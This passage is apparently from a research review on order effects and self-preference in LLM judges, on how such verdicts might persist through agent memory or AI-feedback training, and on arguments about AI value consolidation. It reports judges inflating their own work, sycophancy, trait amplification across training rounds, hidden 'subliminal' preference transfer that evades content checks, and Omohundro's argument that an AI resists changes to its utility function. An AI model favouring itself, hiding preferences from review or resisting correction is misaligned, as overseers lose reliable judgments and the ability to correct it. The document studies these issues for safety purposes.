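Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated the resulting sets on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

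Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

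They then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The table shows the average ratings.

| Actual source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the ratings by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with unlabeled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other model" label lowered them, so part of the gap is a penalty for work labeled as another model's.

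This is the clearest evidence here that apparent authorship matters by itself. It does not directly show commitment, because nothing in the prompt challenged the selection and the judge had not rated it earlier. Attributing the selection to an identical copy of the judge would help show whether the effect depends on authorship or on expecting similar taste.

Other label experiments had mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries of XSUM news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The researchers found no clear effect for Llama 2 or on their other set of news articles, CNN/DailyMail. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical judges ranked their own answers more favorably than outside judges did, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. Chae and colleagues avoided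 model names because a name can bring the model's reputation into the judgment.

*Self-Attribution Bias* reports that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn. Side tests with essays about moral dilemmas showed a similar pattern.

### Few results about moral judgment

Those essays are the only material in these studies that clearly involves moral judgment. The largest self-preference after controls was found in programming, mathematics, factual questions and general helpfulness. Summaries and story elements test style or taste, and a model's preference for its own is weak evidence of whether it would defend a moral verdict.

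Medical advice is an intermediate case. Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on medical conversations, using criteria written by people. Some criteria were as subjective as tone, and the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points on a 100-point scale. But four of the twelve judges were significantly less lenient toward their own answers than toward other models'. Self-preference was stronger on conversations about communication, though that estimate is very uncertain, and it was not stronger on the criteria for communication quality.

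Moral judgments would also make self-preference harder to define. A model that ranks honesty above kindness will tend to write replies that put honesty first, and to rate such replies highly whoever wrote them. If a panel of other models ranks kindness higher, the usual tests will count the first model's ratings as self-preference, even though they reflect a consistent value. Replacing that model's replies with others that the panel rates equally low would not solve this, because the panel might rate the replacements low for a different reason.

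A fairer comparison would use replies by other models that reach the same verdict for the same reasons. If the judge rated those as highly as its own, the simplest explanation would be that it agrees with the verdict. Changing only the label on a single reply would also avoid the problem, since no one would have to decide which moral answer is better.

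## Studies of how a verdict could outlast the conversation, through memory or training

A verdict produced by an order effect could outlast its conversation through saved notes or training. A note affects the model only while the software keeps supplying it, but training can affect every later conversation, including ones unrelated to the original case.

### Notes that an agent rereads

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, often over many sessions. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) explains that agents keep no state of their own, and that memory systems help them stay consistent about facts and goals. These systems typically store text and return it to the context window, so a stored verdict would influence later answers as part of the model's input.

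Suppose an agent screening job applicants rejects candidate L because it judged candidate K first, as in Kang's experiment. It saves the note "frequent job changes count against an applicant" and reads it the next day before judging a third candidate. The order of the first two candidates now affects the third, although the original conversation is gone.

No published study seems to have tested this with moral verdicts. The closest experiment is in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, followed by tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Neither filtering memories for relevance nor adding warnings to the prompt fully solved the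 problem.

Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to stress-test the models, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The memories described a user, not the agent's own past decisions. The experiment shows that an agent can apply a stored preference to cases where it doesn't belong, but the experimenters supplied the preference, so order played no part in creating it.

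Notes can also change when an agent rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustration, not an experimental result, of how repeated summaries could strengthen a recorded preference from "usually prefers" to "prefers" and then "always wants". Adding a correction may not be enough. According to *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), agents sometimes act on an outdated fact even when the update is in the context window, although human reviewers counted fewer such failures than model judges did.

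It is unclear whether these errors would keep growing. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models that revised their own work for ten rounds using their own feedback increasingly overrated it. *Drift No More?* (2025) instead found that models' drift from a user's instructions levels off over a long conversation, and that interventions can change the level at which it settles. Neither study concerns moral verdicts.

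### How a model's judgment becomes training data

A judgment that has changed a model's weights is much harder to find than one in an agent's notes, which a developer can read and delete.

Developers train chat assistants partly on comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses, and a separate *reward model* (also called a preference model) learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the assistant's weights so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the people with a language model.

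Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced an early version of this at the AI company Anthropic. Their model first answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It criticized each answer according to a written principle and then rewrote it, up to four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. After training a model on the rewritten answers, the researchers moved to comparisons:

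1. The model wrote two responses to a prompt.
2. A feedback model received both, marked (A) and (B), with one of 16 principles for choosing between them.
3. Its probabilities for A and B became the label, for example 0.7 and 0.3.
4. A preference model learned from 182,831 of these labels on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the assistant to write responses that the preference model scored highly.

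Order could affect the verdict at the second step, since the feedback model might favor whichever response is marked (A). The description of this step does not mention showing each pair in both orders. If the labels are assigned at random, this bias mostly adds noise. It would do more harm if one kind of response tended to come first, as the larger group did in the self-driving car dilemmas that Oh and Demberg re-examined.

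The feedback model's prompt also began with several worked examples, and their answers could have influenced the label that followed. The order of the principles could also matter in the rewriting stage, since a reply revised first for kindness and then for honesty might differ from one revised in the opposite order. Because the principles were chosen at random, no single order was likely to dominate across thousands of prompts.

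Bai and colleagues found that labels based on probabilities worked much better than *hard labels*, which record only the winner. A label of 0.52 teaches the preference model that a case is close, whereas a hard label marks it as certain. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Training on these probabilities led the assistant to give more extreme responses, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

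### Correcting for order in the labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) measured position bias in models that label training data. They asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to compare pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those pairs, the largest model usually chose the first summary, while the other two usually chose the second.

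To correct for position bias, Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders and used the result as the label. They also tested a version in which the model scores each response separately from 1 to 10, so there are no positions to favor.

To counter position bias, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) recommends evaluating each pair of responses twice with the positions swapped, and *HRLAIF* (2024) includes a step to eliminate the bias from AI labels.

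In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let a model judge its own training data. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and gave each one three scores out of five, which the researchers averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair, unless their scores were equal. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

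The first model learned from human-written examples, the second from the first model's judgments, and the third from the second's. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged better than GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% for the first model to 20.4% for the third.

Scoring responses separately avoids position bias, but one response is still labeled the winner and the other the loser even when their scores barely differ. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that such labels make the model overconfident about responses of similar quality, and that the resulting bias can accumulate over rounds of training. They hypothesize that this is why smaller models stop improving after a few rounds.

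Wang and colleagues counter this by having the model from the previous round rank the same responses and weakening the labels when its ranking disagrees with the current one. If the agreement rate is 0.75, for example, training gives the current ranking a weight of 0.75 and its reverse a weight of 0.25.

Model judgments remain part of ordinary training. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as a supplement to human labels or a replacement for them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues wrote in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (May 2026) that almost all current training pipelines for chat assistants include preference training, in which earlier models write the candidate responses or help rank them. It is less clear how consistently companies correct for order effects when they use models to rank responses.

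Uncorrected quirks in the training data can reach the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models used to judge responses strongly preferred features such as structured formatting, and looked for the source of these biases in the training data of widely used reward models.

### A model trained on its own moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet used a self-judging experiment to test whether rewarding a model for good arguments would improve its moral judgment. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on 156 moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that each dilemma contained two duties that a person could fulfill separately but not together.

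The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. For each perspective, it wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgments. If it preferred a different argument after the swap, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers turned these results into a strength score for each argument, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained the model to write arguments like the higher-scoring ones. The judge shared the model's weights, so it changed during training.

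The table compares the original model with the trained one. The last column shows the original model with four example answers in its prompt. The researchers chose these examples to encourage consistent and independent verdicts.

| Measure | Original | Trained | Original with chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
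| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The study in the first row uses 680 dilemmas without a clear answer. The study in the third row measures moral sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whichever person tells the story.

Training made the model's verdicts firmer but not better grounded. It changed its verdict less often when the options changed position, but it accepted the user's premises more often, was barely less sycophantic and did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may start from whatever the user has said, because that is easiest. Consistent with this explanation, the trained model used words like "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and the judge had given higher scores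 to arguments with more words like "must" and "should".

Some of the improvement in the first row may come from reduced sampling noise. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and at that setting a more decisive model changes its verdict less often by chance.

The direction of the increase in accepted framings is also more certain than its size. The model scored its own replies on this measure. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, its scores also showed an increase, but it flagged 54.3% of the original model's replies, while the self-scoring flagged 5.2%.

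Two further training runs tested whether the result depended on details of the method. In the main run, training rewarded only the visible answer and did not directly adjust the model's private reasoning. One variant adjusted the reasoning as well, and the other replaced the novels with dilemmas written by a model. Both variants made verdicts about as stable under reordering as the main run did, but the resulting models were more sycophantic, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

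The example answers reduced order effects more than training did, without changing any weights. Random examples also lowered the rate of changed verdicts, to 4.3%, but they raised acceptance of the user's framing to 81.4%. A model can therefore show few order effects and still have very poor judgment in other respects.

The gain in consistency did not extend to the model's judging. When it compared human-written arguments, its preference depended on their order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterward. Training counted such pairs as ties, so the growing bias would have weakened the training signal more than it skewed it.

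The experiment does not show that chance ordering determined any of the model's verdicts. It compared arguments in both orders, which made that unlikely, and it rewarded the model for how well it argued, not for which duty it put first. The results show how often verdicts changed, but not whether another run would have ended with different ones.

### Repeated rounds of training

A verdict that survives one round of training might grow stronger in the next. Roe and colleagues tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about people and a superstitious belief in luck. They trained a model to show a trait, used its outputs to train another model, and repeated the process.

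In most experiments, each round started from the original model, so only the generated text carried the trait forward. The trait usually stayed about the same or faded. One trait, a mystical and emotional tone, lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. When the training data consisted of documents instead of chat replies, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

The exceptions were very sensitive to small changes. Belief in luck grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but faded when it had learned from 26. When the researchers repeated the 24-example experiment ten times with the same first model but different random choices afterward, the belief never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repetitions. Chance can therefore affect where such a process ends, although here it came from sampling and training, not from the order of moral cases.

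With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous model. The researchers always marked the newer model's response as better than the original model's, to imitate users who prefer each update. The models remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. Restarting from the original model each round almost always removed the growth.

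The researchers fixed the preference in advance, so no model judged the responses in this experiment. The experiment shows that repeated pressure in one direction can strengthen a trait, but not that a model's own judgments would create that pressure. It also used small models and datasets, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

A model's preference might also reach another model through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers and a student model trains on them. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

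Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect with ordinary language. Student models trained on a teacher model's paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's favorite animal, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. Checking the content of the training text would not catch a preference that spreads this way.

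However, the effect appears to be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it mainly in two small open models that they trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when they added an intermediate number of these, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

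This makes accidental transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI has not published how its finetuning service works. All of these experiments used simple preferences, mostly for animals, that the models were instructed to have. A moral verdict caused by an order effect would be a weaker and less consistent signal.

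### An urn and a rule that sharpens majorities

Two toy models illustrate when an early accident could have a lasting effect, though neither describes how any real system trains. In both, x is the share of judgments that favor verdict A over verdict B in some type of close dilemma.

The first is an urn that starts with one red ball (A) and one blue ball (B). Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. Each ball stands for a judgment, so each new judgment copies a randomly chosen earlier one. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The share of red eventually settles, but it can do so anywhere between 0 and 1.

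Early draws matter most. The expected final share of red is two-thirds if the first ball is red and one-third if it is blue, whereas the 98th draw can change the share by at most one percentage point. The urn is therefore path-dependent even though it has no built-in bias toward either color.

Now suppose that a fixed share h of the new balls comes from outside, from people who are evenly divided between A and B. The chance that the next ball is red becomes

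(1 − h)x + h/2.

This is below x when x is above one half, and above x when x is below one half. Any fixed share of outside labels eventually brings the urn back to one half, but the return can be very slow. With 10% outside labels, the number of balls has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the expected distance from one half; with 20%, about 32-fold.

The second toy model assumes that training exaggerates majorities. After each round, the share x becomes

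f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

A majority of 60% becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The rule doubles the log-odds each time, so without outside labels any majority grows toward 100%. With outside labels, the next share is

(1 − h)f(x) + h/2.

An even split is still a possible outcome, but it is stable only if outside labels make up at least half of the total. Below that level there are two stable outcomes,

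x = (1 ± √(1 − 2h)) / 2.

| Share of outside labels | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 1 |
| 10% | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.11 and 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 50% or more | 0.50 |

When 20% of the labels come from outside, a model that starts at 0.52 gets close to 0.89 within ten rounds, and one that starts at 0.48 gets equally close to 0.11. A slight order effect in the first round could therefore determine which value the model approaches, whereas in the urn its influence would fade.

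Which toy model fits better depends on the training. Training on labels that preserve probabilities is more like the urn, because a 52% preference stays at 52%. Hard labels can sharpen preferences far more than the formula does if they turn every 52% preference into a certain win. Experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that sharpening is not automatic, since most traits did not grow and reliable growth required continued training in one direction.

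The outside labels also have to be about the verdict in question. In the data that Bai and colleagues used, people supplied about 43% of the comparisons, but only on helpfulness. A model supplied all the harmlessness labels. People had some influence over those labels through the written principles, and the toy models leave out that influence.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to show each pair in both orders and average the results, or count a reversal as a tie. This removes most position bias before it becomes training data. Randomizing the order requires only one judgment per pair instead of two. It leaves errors in individual labels, but these largely cancel out over many similar pairs.

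Judging each case in a fresh context window prevents carryover from earlier verdicts, but worked examples in the prompt can still influence the judgment, so they need to be varied too.

Human labels provide an outside influence like the one in the toy models, but people also show order effects, so they too should see cases in different orders. Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone. However, they measured how much people liked the resulting responses, not whether separate training runs ended with the same verdicts.

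Using several different judges can help because their biases may be opposite, as they were for the larger and smaller PaLM 2 models. Disagreement between judges also identifies close cases, where a hard label would be misleading. But judges with the same bias will make the same mistakes, and an earlier version of the same model, as in *CREAM*, is probably a weaker check than an unrelated model. A judge may also favor its own text, and swapping the order of the answers does not correct this.

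In a direct test, researchers would label the same close dilemmas twice, once with option X always printed first and once with option Y first. They would train several copies of one model on each set of labels, and further copies on labels averaged over both orders, then give all the copies new dilemmas in fresh context windows. If verdicts differed more between the first two groups than among copies within each group, the order of the options would have had a lasting effect. The copies trained on averaged labels would show how much of that effect averaging removes.

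## The argument from order effects to long-run value consolidation

An order effect that ends with its conversation would still matter if it were an early sign of how AI systems will settle their values. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will have values that conflict.
2. They will resolve these conflicts into one consistent set of values.
3. Which set they end up with will depend on the order in which they resolve the conflicts.
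4. They will keep the result.
5. The order effects in present models are an early instance of this process.

Premises 1 to 4 are about future systems and could all be true even if premise 5 is false. Path-dependent consolidation would then be a real danger, but reordering questions for today's models would reveal little about it. The theoretical work on the first four premises is often about human values, and none of the works below defends the fifth.

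### Conflicting goals and contradictory values

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk about self-improving machines, Omohundro (2009) assumes conflict between goals. His example is a chess-playing machine that also has to play checkers. Before acting, it must decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other.

Having two goals isn't enough to satisfy premise 1, though, because consolidation requires values with no fixed exchange rate between them, or with contradictory rates. If the machine always treats one win at chess as worth three at checkers, the goals compete for its time, but their relative worth is already fixed.

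Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimization, a standard technique for pursuing several objectives, cannot recognize hard choices. A choice is hard in this sense when an agent pursues several objectives at once and the options are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them.

People often hold contradictory values. Stuart Armstrong, who has written extensively about how an AI could infer human preferences, describes human values as "contradictory, underdefined, changeable, and manipulable". Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls it a "muddle" when, for example, someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up similar contradictions, but that is an empirical question.

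The evidence is mixed on how much inconsistency remains to be resolved. Mazeika and colleagues found preference cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in their largest models, which suggests that little remains. However, their 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would still mean about 207,000 cycles. Many of these probably involve options that the model ranks almost equally.

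Ajayi and colleagues point out that failing to extend a preference to an improved option is also a kind of cycle. The model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, yet prefers B to the improved A. They also mention the more basic objection that a language model may have no evaluative core and may instead be a superposition of many possible characters. Two contradictory answers could then come from two characters, and there would be no single system whose values conflict.

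### Pressure toward consistency

Omohundro also gives a well-known argument for premise 2. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its situation by its own standards. He cites a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing in return, if it doesn't behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. A self-improving AI could examine its own structure for all such weaknesses, whereas competitors and natural selection remove only the ones that someone is currently exploiting.

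Omohundro adds the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources. There may also be less demanding remedies than a complete ranking. For example, the traveling system could refuse to return to any city it has left. If it started in Chicago, it would move to New York and then Memphis, and stop there. If it started in New York, it would end up in Chicago. It would no longer waste resources, and where it stopped would depend on its history, but its values would not have consolidated, because all three preferences would be unchanged.

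*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already rational to some degree. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the idea that human rationality consists in maximizing preference satisfaction. If they are right, a system could become more rational in the way people do without moving toward a single utility function. Wang's argument raises a different problem, since a system can't set out to resolve a hard choice that it is unable to recognize.

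Developers could instead supply the pressure toward consistency. Ajayi and colleagues argue that an agent is hard to trust if its choice in one situation does little to predict its choice in another, and they suggest using tests like theirs as a reward signal to train more coherent agents. Mazeika and colleagues directly changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Methods like these could make premise 2 true even if no AI sought consistency on its own. They would also weaken premise 3, because order would have less influence on the values the model ends up with if a developer picked the target.

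### Three rankings from the same leanings

Suppose a system leans toward A over B, B over C, and C over A, all equally strongly. It settles these comparisons one at a time and drops any leaning that contradicts what it has already settled. If it first settles on A over B and then on B over C, it has ranked A above C, so it must drop its leaning toward C over A.

| First two comparisons | Leaning it drops | Final ranking |
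|---|---|---|
| A–B, then B–C | C over A | A, B, C |
| B–C, then C–A | A over B | B, C, A |
| C–A, then A–B | B over C | C, A, B |

Swapping the first two comparisons in any row doesn't change the ranking, so the six possible sequences produce three rankings. The ranking always goes against the system's initial leaning on whichever comparison came last. Each option finishes first in one ranking and last in another, although the system began with the same leanings every time.

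This result depends on the rule as well as on the cycle. Suppose the system drops its oldest decision whenever there is a contradiction. The sequence A–B, B–C, C–A now produces the ranking B, C, A instead of A, B, C. Order still matters, but the ranking keeps changing if the comparisons keep coming up. When A–B returns, the ranking becomes C, A, B, and when B–C returns, it becomes A, B, C.

A third rule takes the strength of each leaning into account. Let the leaning toward A over B have strength 4, B over C strength 3, and C over A strength 1. Each option gains the strength of the leaning in its favor and loses the strength of the one against it:

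A = 4 − 1 = 3, B = 3 − 4 = −1, C = 1 − 3 = −2.

The ranking is A, B, C whatever the order, because addition gives the same total in any sequence. The first rule could have done much worse here, because a system that started with B–C and C–A would have dropped its strongest leaning.

Stuart Armstrong's work takes a similar approach to human preferences. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he describes the goal as extracting one consistent reward function from inconsistent data about a single person. *Full toy model for preference learning* tries the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI does most of the inference, guided by assumptions that people build in. The procedure weights the preferences and adds them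 up, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

Order can still affect which preferences go into the sum. Questions can create new preferences, so Armstrong's procedure uses short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. Adding also can't decide between equally strong leanings. If all three strengths in the example were 1, every option would score zero.

No rule can remove this problem in general. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) proves, for one formal way of representing preferences, that conflicting statements may have no middle ground or more than one. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, has the same limitation. It reduces the influence of order because an early judgment is as open to revision as a late one. But in the example with equal strengths,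 giving up any one of the three leanings restores consistency, so there are three equilibria and no reason to prefer any of them.

Yudkowsky considers a related possibility in his proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The programmers have to choose an initial definition of what humanity would want, which the process then improves. He writes that different initial definitions might lead to different self-consistent end states, or all to the same one, and that he would accept several end states as long as each was a good place to live.

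This is dependence on the starting point, which is weaker than premise 3. Yudkowsky comes closer to path dependence when he discusses steps that can't be undone. A process that starts from humanity's collective wishes can later give each person control over their own affairs, but one that starts with individual control can't later return to a collective decision. The order matters because taking one step first can rule out the other.

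It is also unclear whether an order-dependent result would be a mistake. According to idealizing subjectivism, a view in metaethics, what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value after an ideal process of learning and reflection. If reading the same books in two different orders would leave a person with different values, defenders of this view need a reason to call one order ideal. They can't argue that one order leads to the right values, because the view defines the right values as the outcome of the ideal process.

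Order can also matter without a cycle, when a system draws a general rule from a single case. Suppose its first hard case is a patient who asks about a bad diagnosis, and the system decides to tell the truth. It adopts the rule that honesty comes before kindness, and later tells a nervous friend exactly what was wrong with his speech. If it had met the friend first, it might have spared his feelings, adopted the opposite rule and misled the patient. Since cycles seem to be rare in large models, this may be the more likely way for order to matter.

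### Whether the result would last

Omohundro supports premise 4 by arguing that changing a utility function usually leads to bad results by the standards of the current one. For example, an agent that loves books has reason to resist a modification that would make it burn them. He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, it might take up so much memory that deleting parts of it is worthwhile, or an agent might gain from adding a desire for revenge that deters others from harming it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe the arguments for drives such as preserving one's utility function as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical.

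The argument applies most clearly to a system that already has a settled utility function. A system with cyclic leanings has no such function to protect, and dropping one of its leanings is itself a change of values. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore consistent only if the system is willing to change its values at first and unwilling later. It would then protect whichever ranking it reached, even one that came from an accident of order, so the early period would have an outsized influence.

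Some theoretical work treats this as a danger to design against. If a young AI finds human wishes too contradictory or unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, instead of guessing. He also says the initial process should not begin with irreversible steps already taken. Armstrong's approach accepts more permanence, on the grounds that human preferences will probably stabilize soon anyway and that a deliberate synthesis is better than a random walk to stability. A commenter in the discussion of *A theory of human values* objects that such a scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understands how philosophical reasoning works.

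Whether a language model's ranking is permanent also depends on the developer. The developer can retrain or replace the model, so the ranking would last only if the next version inherited it.

### Comparing the process with the experiments

Premise 5 requires a resemblance between the three-ranking process and what present models do. The table compares them on five points.

| Feature of the process | What present evidence does |
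|---|---|
| A real conflict between values | Shows it in some choices |
| A resolution that constrains later ones | Shows an influence, but often in the wrong direction |
| Persistence | Contradicts it for ordinary conversations; leaves memory and training untested |
| Endorsement of the result | Does not bear on it |
| Spread to new cases | Does not bear on it directly |

A model's split verdicts on close dilemmas are evidence of conflict, as are preference cycles like the one Chawla and colleagues found in a model's choices of whom to sacrifice. Order effects that come only from position bias don't involve this conflict.

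The second point holds only if an earlier decision makes the model give up a leaning it would otherwise follow. The verdicts that Huang and Zhang planted had some of this effect, but only on a second verdict about the same story. When the questions differed, an earlier answer often pushed the next one the opposite way. No published study seems to have tested the crucial case, which is whether a model that has chosen A over B and B over C in one conversation then chooses A over C despite leaning toward C.

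An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights, so a verdict reached in one does not persist in the model. Roe and colleagues passed traits from one model to the next through training, but they chose those traits in advance. Nobody has shown that a verdict caused by an arbitrary ordering ended up in a model's weights.

A system endorses a result if it would keep that result after learning what produced it. The choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found is at most loosely related to endorsement, because they didn't tell Gemma that seeing its answer had raised its confidence. To test for endorsement, experimenters would have to show a model that its verdict depended on the order of the cases and ask whether it stands by the verdict. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a model that keeps an order-dependent ranking endorses it or hasn't noticed that it depends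 on the order.

The ladder tests by Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a single verdict would spread unevenly, while the agents that Dabas and colleagues tested applied stored preferences too widely. Neither study involved a preference created by an order effect.

### The dispute over the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that order effects are short-lived in the laboratory because most experiments remove the conditions under which they could accumulate. Researchers clear the context window between trials to get clean measurements. An agent that works for months and rereads its own notes has no such reset, and its early decisions can shape the notes it uses for later ones. Models also rank responses used to train their successors, so one model's judgments can affect later models.

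Critics can reply that this shows only that earlier answers can affect later ones, and that the effect doesn't look like consolidation. In the conversation experiments, the last argument tended to have the most influence, whereas the three-ranking process favors the first decision. The influence of an earlier answer can also change direction with the system prompt, as it did in one Qwen model. A process that makes answers more alike under one set of instructions and less alike under another won't build a consistent set of values.

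Recency is a weaker objection than it seems, because the rule that favors recent decisions also produced different rankings from different sequences. That rule would keep changing the rankings until something stopped the process, such as the end of a training run, which would preserve the last ranking. The objection that order effects change direction is harder to answer. A supporter could reply that a deployed agent usually keeps the same instructions for a long time, so the direction might be stable in practice. But a stable contrast effect would make the agent's values less consistent over time.

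Critics also point to measurement artifacts. If a model changes its verdict because it favors the word "no", its values haven't changed. Supporters reply that artifacts affect training in the same way as judgments do. If one kind of option usually came first in the training comparisons, a judge's position bias could become a real preference in the trained model. That preference would be a lasting value, but it would have arisen by accident and not from resolving a conflict, so it supports a worry about biased training data more than it supports premise 5.

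The last major objection is that developers can average a model's judgments over different orders. This works for the order of options within a comparison, which the developer controls, but not for the order in which an agent encounters cases, since each agent has only one history. Critics can answer that companies run many copies of a model and could pool their records so that no single history dominates.

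In the three-ranking example, pooling the copies' rankings would remove the effect of order but bring back the original cycle. If a third of the copies end with A, B, C, a third with B, C, A and a third with C, A, B, then two-thirds rank A above B, two-thirds rank B above C, and two-thirds rank C above A. Pooling helps the critic, because no copy's history decides the outcome. But it leaves the conflict unresolved, so a later step of training or deployment would still have to break the tie, and order could matter there.

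Supporters therefore argue mostly from future conditions, while critics argue from how present models behave. Long-running agents may not behave like today's models, but their notes and links to training aren't enough to show that order effects will turn into stable values.

### An experiment with three sequences

A direct test would reproduce the three-ranking process with real dilemmas. Researchers would first look for sets of three values, such as honesty, loyalty and fairness, for which a model's choices in fresh context windows form a cycle or are close to ties. They would balance the order of the options in each dilemma so that position bias couldn't create a cycle.

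Copies of the model would then act as agents, working through the same dilemmas and recording the reasons for each decision in a notebook. One group would get the honesty–loyalty cases first, then loyalty–fairness, then fairness–honesty. A second group would start with loyalty–fairness and a third with fairness–honesty, and both would continue in the same circular order. At the end, each copy would get new dilemmas to test how it ranks the three values.

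The rule that favors earlier decisions predicts a different ranking for each of the three groups. If order had no effect, all three groups would produce the same mix of rankings, so on average at most a third of runs could match their group's predicted ranking. A rate well above one-third would therefore be evidence of path dependence. The rule that favors recent decisions also predicts a different ranking for each group, and the two rules never predict the same ranking for the same group, so the results could show which rule fits better.

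The final dilemmas would need to come under several conditions:

| Condition for the final dilemmas | What a match with the prediction would show |
|---|---|
| Same conversation | Earlier decisions constrain later ones |
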